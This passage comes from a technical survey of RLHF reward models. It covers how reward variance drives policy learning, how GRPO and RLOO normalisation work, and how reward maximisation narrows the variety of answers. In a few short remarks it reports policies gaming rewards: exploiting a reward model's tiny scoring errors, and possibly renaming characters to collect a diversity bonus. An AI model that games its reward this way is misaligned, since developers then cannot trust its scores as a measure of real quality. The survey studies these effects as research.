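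| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.140 | **0.167** | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | **0.099** | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of three reward models came first for at least one policy, though the leads in the first and last rows are within the variation between runs. The Tulu reward model trained the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama policy better than GRM Llama did, despite scoring lower on RewardBench (74.5 compared with 90.9).

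RM-Gemma's scores had the highest variance with every policy and always rose the most, but it never produced the best policy. It ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own answers correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models. High variance makes a policy learn faster, but what it learns depends on whether the scores are right.

Variance depends on the policy, so changing the policy can also raise the variance. Razin and colleagues studied this in 2023 with GPT-2 and T5 models on seven text generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had almost no spread in reward even though the average reward was low, and reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to those prompts. Higher learning rates, a temperature setting and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement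 learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the examples reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

### What normalisation changes

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without making the reward model any more informative, so variances should be compared on a common scale. In the experiments above, the team sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, then standardized each reward model's 5,000 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

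After this step, the total variance of the scores is 1, and it splits into two parts:

$$1 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_y[r(x,y)]\big]}_{\text{between answers to one prompt}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\bar r(x)\big]}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The average reward variance measures how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt. Dividing the scores by their overall standard deviation makes their total variance 1, so ArmoRM's figure of 0.256 means that about three-quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. RLOO cancels the variation between prompts because it compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. Dividing by the overall standard deviation can therefore slow the policy's learning just because the reward model's average score differs a lot from prompt to prompt. This may account for some of ArmoRM's slow start.

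The team checked the effect by dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of its average within-prompt variance instead, which gives every reward model the same average variance at the start of training. The originally measured variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in the reward model's own score, and 0.28 with the gain in true reward. The first theorem cannot explain these remaining correlations, since it depends only on the average variance. The cause may be how unevenly the variance is distributed across prompts, as with the shrunken ArmoRM.

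Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant does not fix the slow learning caused by a narrow spread of scores. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it made little difference to the results. When the true gradient is tiny, the estimate from a few sampled answers is mostly noise, and larger scores amplify the noise too. Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales the gradient of each batch, so it already cancels much of a change in overall scale. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam's rescaling does not help individual prompts with low variance, because other prompts in the batch still outweigh them.

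#### GRPO's division by the group's spread

GRPO normalises each prompt separately, dividing by the standard deviation of its sampled group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for rewards of 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and the update is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average directions that favour correct and incorrect answers. Without the division, it is $\sigma^2$ times that difference. RLOO does not divide, so its update is the same as this second one apart from a constant.

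With four of eight answers correct, the multiplier is 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it. With one correct, the values are 0.33 and 0.11. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. When all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from them in either version. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates.

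Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but the division enlarges their small gaps, as it does with the verdict probabilities of reasoning judges. In the example with answers A, B and C, about 92% of groups of eight contain no C. The scores in such a group take only two values, and after the division both reward models give the same scores, so model 2's tiny gap between A and B counts as much as model 1's large one. When a group has three different scores, the division preserves their relative spacing. For example, in a group with four As, three Bs and one C, B gets +0.54 under model 1 but −0.29 under model 2.

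Dividing scores by their spread may also enlarge a gap that is only an error. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trained image generators, found that reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores. Dividing by the small spread turned trivial differences into large updates, and the generator learned to exploit those differences.

*RAGEN-2* separates the part of a reward that depends on the answer from random noise, and only the first part contributes to the gradient on average. A judge that samples its reasoning can produce such noise. A scalar reward model always gives the same text the same score, so its errors depend on the answer and the policy learns them.

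The correlations between variance and learning were measured with RLOO, so they may not hold for GRPO. In a partial repeat of the test of public reward models with GRPO, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest true gain for the Pythia policy, at 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. For the fine-tuned Llama policy, the gains were too close to distinguish.

### Which design choices raise useful variance

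Higher variance is useful only if the larger gaps between scores reflect real differences in quality. The clearest measured way to achieve this is to change the reward model's training data rather than its architecture. In the main Pythia experiment, replacing all the off-policy training pairs with on-policy pairs doubled the variance and raised on-policy accuracy by 7 points. The same change had almost no effect on variance when the policy's fine-tuning data came from the reward models' training set, probably because the two sources of answers were already similar.

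Combining several scores into one can also reduce their spread. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge to grade health answers against lists of criteria, grouped into five classes such as accuracy and completeness. Over 16 answers per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the average variance was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes and 0.10 for the combined score.

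The reason is that an answer with a high score in one class often has a lower one in another, and averaging evens this out. If the classes all have variance $\sigma^2$, weights $\beta_m$ that add up to 1, and correlations of at most $\rho$, the variance of the combined score is at most

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\Big)$$

With five equal weights and a correlation of 0.5, it is at most 60% of the variance of a single class.

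Lan and colleagues then trained policies on one class at a time. At all four model sizes, these policies scored higher than those trained on the combined score, for example 0.716 versus 0.690 at 4 billion parameters and 0.788 versus 0.762 at 14 billion. The GRPO objective they describe divides by the spread of scores in each group, which cancels a simple difference in scale, so the gain may instead come from the changed ranking of answers or from the training schedule. The order of the classes also affected the results.

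Combining scores can help when a single reward would often be tied. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, adds up rewards for format, reasoning steps, the final label and other qualities. If every answer in a group has the same label, differences in the other rewards still give GRPO a training signal. Early in training, 28% of the answers had formatting errors, so some of this variance teaches the model formatting rather than fact-checking.

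A developer can also reshape the scores after the reward model produces them. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) adjust the scores in each group to maximize their variance within fixed limits, without changing their weighted average or reversing the order of any two answers. For example, if four answers are equally likely and the limits are 0 and 1, scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 become 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The adjusted scores in each group take at most three different values.

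In tests with a Pythia policy and the two GRM reward models, this adjustment raised the true reward faster than ordinary GRPO, over four runs each. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the higher variance, but GRPO already divides by the spread, so the new spacing of the scores is a more likely cause. The adjustment also erases some distinctions, such as the one between 0.9 and 0.6, which could matter more once most of the policy's answers are good.

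For most other choices there is only conjecture. *RewardAnything* (2025) lists high variance as an advantage of scoring each answer separately, whereas *Pref-GRPO* found that such scores cluster tightly, at least for images. No one seems to have measured how a reward model's backbone or size affects its variance with everything else equal. Results from the public reward models suggest that neither determines the variance. GRM Gemma and RM-Gemma both have about 2 billion parameters and come from the same model family, but with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, GRM Gemma had the lowest variance of the four (0.405) and RM-Gemma had the highest (0.549).

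*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proposes training reward models to leave a larger margin between good and bad answers. It also suggests that ensembles might make very low variance less likely, but it tests neither idea. A larger margin on the training pairs might not carry over to the policy's own answers, and averaging an ensemble's scores could even reduce the variance, for the same reason that averaging over the five classes did.

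## How the reward model changes the variety of answers

Large gaps between reward scores help a policy learn quickly, but they also make it favour its top-scoring answers more heavily. Most prompts have several good answers, and a policy that learns to favour one can almost stop producing the others, which researchers call mode collapse.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the size of the effect. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an accurate reward model scores the first answer $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, higher than the second. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the best policy has the odds

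$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives the first answer 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that this relationship between $\beta$ and the odds holds for both RLHF and DPO, and gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the first answer.

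| People who prefer the first answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

The reward model in this example predicts people's choices perfectly, so the loss of variety comes from maximising its score. Wider gaps between scores would reduce the variety of the policy's answers further.

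Whether the narrowing does harm depends on why people disagree. In HH-RLHF, raters disagree on 37% of pairs, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. Favouring the majority removes such error, but if people disagree because they hold different values, the minority's view nearly disappears from the policy's answers.

The KL penalty preserves some variety in a policy's answers, but not much at its usual strength. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, because its one coefficient controls both how varied the policy stays and how closely it follows the starting model. However, removing the penalty reduces variety further. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising reward alone leads to a degenerate distribution. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning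 for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy.

Even if two good answers get equal scores, the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged, so an answer that the starting model wrote 100 times as often as the other stays 100 times as likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with equal rewards and a weak penalty, the best policy tends to be concentrated, whichever direction of the KL divergence the penalty uses.

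Training can also widen an imbalance between answers well before the policy nears the optimum. In the simplified setting where the push on an answer is its probability times its lead over the average score, two answers with the same above-average score and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 get pushes in the ratio of 3 to 1, so the more common answer pulls further ahead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is itself a cause of collapse, and that poor exploration and weak regularisation do not fully explain it.

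### Measuring variety

Answers can differ in their wording, their meaning or their approach to a problem, and each kind of difference needs its own measure:

- Distinct n-grams is the share of short phrases in a set of answers that are different from one another. Long answers repeat more phrases, so a variant called EAD adjusts for length.
- Embedding similarity compares meanings. A network such as Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. Some studies report the distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.
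- The Vendi score estimates how many clusters of meaning a set of answers contains. It is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen answers that form two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across them, score 2. If the groups have 15 answers and 1, the score is 1.26.
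- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

Narrowing can lower pass@k on hard problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one method and 40% use another, but only the second method works. If the second method always succeeds and the policy uses it half the time, 16 attempts are almost certain to include a correct one. After the sharpening in the earlier example, the policy uses it only 1.7% of the time, and pass@16 falls to 24%. Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because it also rises when a policy becomes more accurate.

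These measures can change in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On creative writing, EAD rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The finished model's stories were more similar to each other, even though their wording was more varied.

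Some of a weak model's variety consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance again among correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. On HumanEval, a coding test, under 10% remained, because training had mainly removed wrong programs.

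Variety among correct answers is useful when a system takes a majority vote over many samples. Two of the Olmo models were each about 49% accurate on algebra problems, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Voting over 16 samples raised that model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

### How much of the loss comes from the reward

A policy may lose most of its variety before a reward model scores any of its answers. Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of Olmo 3 through their training stages. The Think version reasons before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero version goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

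| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues link Think's large early loss of variety to its fine-tuning data, which came from only two other models. Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average but a large one on some tasks. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's.

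Among the RL-Zero models, the one trained with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the pretrained model's variety, the one trained with rewards for working code kept 88%, and those trained on mathematics fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail test of a program narrows the policy more because it is more specific. But each kind of reward was used with different prompts, so the prompts may explain some or all of the difference. The comparison also did not test different designs of learned reward model.

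A policy may also retain variety because it has learned little. On creative writing, the RL-Zero models kept about all of the pretrained model's variety, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the variety, but the judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

### Repetition across prompts

A policy can also lose variety across prompts, responding to very different requests in the same way. Raychev and colleagues found an extreme case in creative writing, where 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. The policy had 4 billion parameters and was trained with an answer-only judge of the same size.

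The judge could not detect an opening repeated across prompts, because it compared two stories for one prompt at a time. If both stories had the same opening, the opening could not affect the judge's choice. If only one had it and the judge favored that opening, training made it more common. A scalar reward model has the same limitation, since it scores each answer without access to the policy's answers to other prompts.

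The matching policy trained with a reasoning judge had fewer duplicate lines, although its stories also converged on a style. This is the closest thing to a comparison of how reward model designs affect variety, but it covers stored stories from only two settings, and the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating in this setting, so the reference evaluator evidently penalized the repetition little, if at all.

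### Scoring equally good answers alike

Ordinary accuracy tests cannot detect a reward model's arbitrary preference between two equally good answers, because neither ranking is wrong. *RewardBench 2* includes a test for this, called Ties, with 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

The score combines two checks. The first is whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The second is whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The second check is included because becoming correct should raise the policy's reward more than settling on a single correct answer does.

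A reward model can pass both checks and still remove most of the policy's variety. Suppose it scores "red" at 5.3, the other six colours at 5.0 and every wrong answer below 1. The margin between right and wrong answers is more than 4, far larger than the 0.3 gap between "red" and the other colours. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of "red" against each other colour by $e^3$, or about 20. A policy that started with all seven colours equally likely would eventually answer "red" 77% of the time, or 99% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.05.

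GRPO can make small reward gaps matter even more because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose one answer in a group is "red" and the other seven are different correct colours, all with the same slightly lower reward. "Red" then gets an advantage of +2.6 and the others get −0.4. A single correct answer among seven equally bad ones would get the same advantage.

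Larger reward models tend to do better on Ties. With the same recipe, a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 88.3 and one built on the 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.4. Skywork's newer Llama-based reward models scored 81.2 at 8 billion parameters and 67.7 at 3 billion. The output format seems to matter less. Among the benchmark's leading models, language models acting as judges scored between 67.2 and 90.6, and the other leading models scored between 67.4 and 88.9.

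The link between a reward model's Ties score and the variety of a policy's answers is still only theoretical. Ties scores correlated weakly with best-of-16 results, which the team expected because none of the tasks tested the skill Ties measures. The PPO experiments reported the policies' task scores, not the variety of their answers. But arbitrary gaps in reward do exist in practice, such as those Christian and colleagues found between words like "freedom" and "love".

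### Adding variety to the reward

If maximising one score narrows the policy, a developer can add a second reward for variety. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the policy a bonus for writing text that a small network failed to predict. After each token, the network predicts the hidden state that will follow, and the bonus grows with its error:

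$$r_t = r_t^{\text{reward model}} + \eta\, r_t^{\text{curiosity}}$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The network keeps learning during the run, so if the policy often writes one kind of passage, that kind becomes predictable and its bonus shrinks. A token gets no bonus if it was the policy's most likely choice, so about 20% of tokens are eligible.

Sun and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama policies with PPO, with and without the bonus, and sampled 10 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. These are three of their eight comparisons:

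| Policy and task | Training | Distinct n-grams | Embedding similarity (lower is more varied) | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, summaries | Fine-tuning only | 0.404 | 0.538 | −0.52 |
| | PPO | 0.213 | 0.702 | 0.90 |
| | PPO with bonus | 0.284 | 0.672 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B, summaries | Fine-tuning only | 0.358 | 0.544 | 0.62 |
| | PPO | 0.118 | 0.760 | 2.02 |
| | PPO with bonus | 0.136 | 0.748 | 2.02 |
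| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | Fine-tuning only | 0.197 | 0.689 | 0.59 |
| | PPO | 0.181 | 0.768 | 1.35 |
| | PPO with bonus | 0.222 | 0.735 | 1.43 |

The bonus raised variety without lowering the score, so ordinary PPO had reduced variety more than was necessary to reach that score. The score is weak evidence of quality because it comes from the same reward model that was used to train the policies. But GPT-4's ratings on MT-Bench were higher with the bonus for all four policies, for example 5.68 compared with 5.35 for Gemma 2B.

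However, most of the lost variety did not come back. On summaries, Gemma 2B regained 37% of the loss in distinct n-grams and 18% of the loss in embedding similarity, while Gemma 7B regained less than a tenth of either. Giving the bonus on every token did not help. On summaries, it left Gemma 2B's variety about the same and lowered its score from 0.95 to 0.88. A stronger KL penalty also increased variety, but it somewhat lowered the reward model's score.

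Sun and colleagues also tested an earlier method that directly rewards answers for differing from one another in wording and embeddings. It raised distinct n-grams in Gemma 7B's summaries to 0.145, more than the curiosity bonus did. But the summaries also became more alike in meaning, with embedding similarity rising to 0.775, and the reward model's score fell to 1.87.

A narrower bonus can target one kind of repetition. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses a reward that favors groups of stories with different named entities, such as characters and places. At its best setting, the reward cut the share of repeated entities by about half. A policy could get much of that reward by renaming characters without changing the plot, so the result is weaker evidence that the plots became more varied.

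Slocum and colleagues change the training objective instead, by giving variety its own coefficient, $\alpha$. In their method, the odds of the two answers become

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives the standard optimum. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the answer that 60% of people prefer appears 98% of the time at the standard optimum, 88% with $\alpha$ at 0.2, and 60% with $\alpha$ at 1. Raising $\alpha$ above $\beta$ amounts to adding a reward for answers that the policy rarely writes.

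In tests on Mistral 7B, the ordinary DPO model tended to reuse the same name for the doctor in a short story. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, varied the stories but also produced strings of non-words. The DPO version of the new method increased variety with much less damage. It worked best at settings between the standard optimum and exact proportions, because quality fell when $\alpha$ was too high.

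Other remedies address imbalances between good answers more directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides rewards by the outcome's probability, which offsets the advantage of common answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) redistributes the training signal among correct answers to even out their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues define a target that gives weight to several good answers.

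### Whether architecture matters

The evidence so far does not show that the trade-off between quality and variety depends on the reward model's architecture. Even the comparison of judges by Raychev and colleagues does not isolate the effect of architecture. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tracked the entropy of a policy's answers, a measure of their unpredictability, separately for tasks scored by different kinds of reward. Entropy fell steadily over training, but this does not isolate the effect of the reward, because each kind was used on different tasks and the paper compares training methods, not reward models.

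Architecture could plausibly affect variety by changing the reward gaps between equally good answers. If five reward models each score a different colour of the rainbow 0.3 higher than the rest, their mean raises each of those colours by only 0.06. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.06 multiplies the odds of a colour by 1.8, whereas a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by 20. An ensemble might therefore preserve variety, unless its members give the same colour the highest score. A judge that gives whole-number grades would also produce more exact ties than a scalar model. Both ideas follow from the formula but still need testing on trained policies.

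A fair test would train copies of one policy against reward models that differ only in architecture, then compare how varied the policies' answers are at equal quality. Comparing them after the same number of training steps could mislead, because a reward model with larger gaps between its scores changes the policy more in those steps, and that alone may make the answers less varied.
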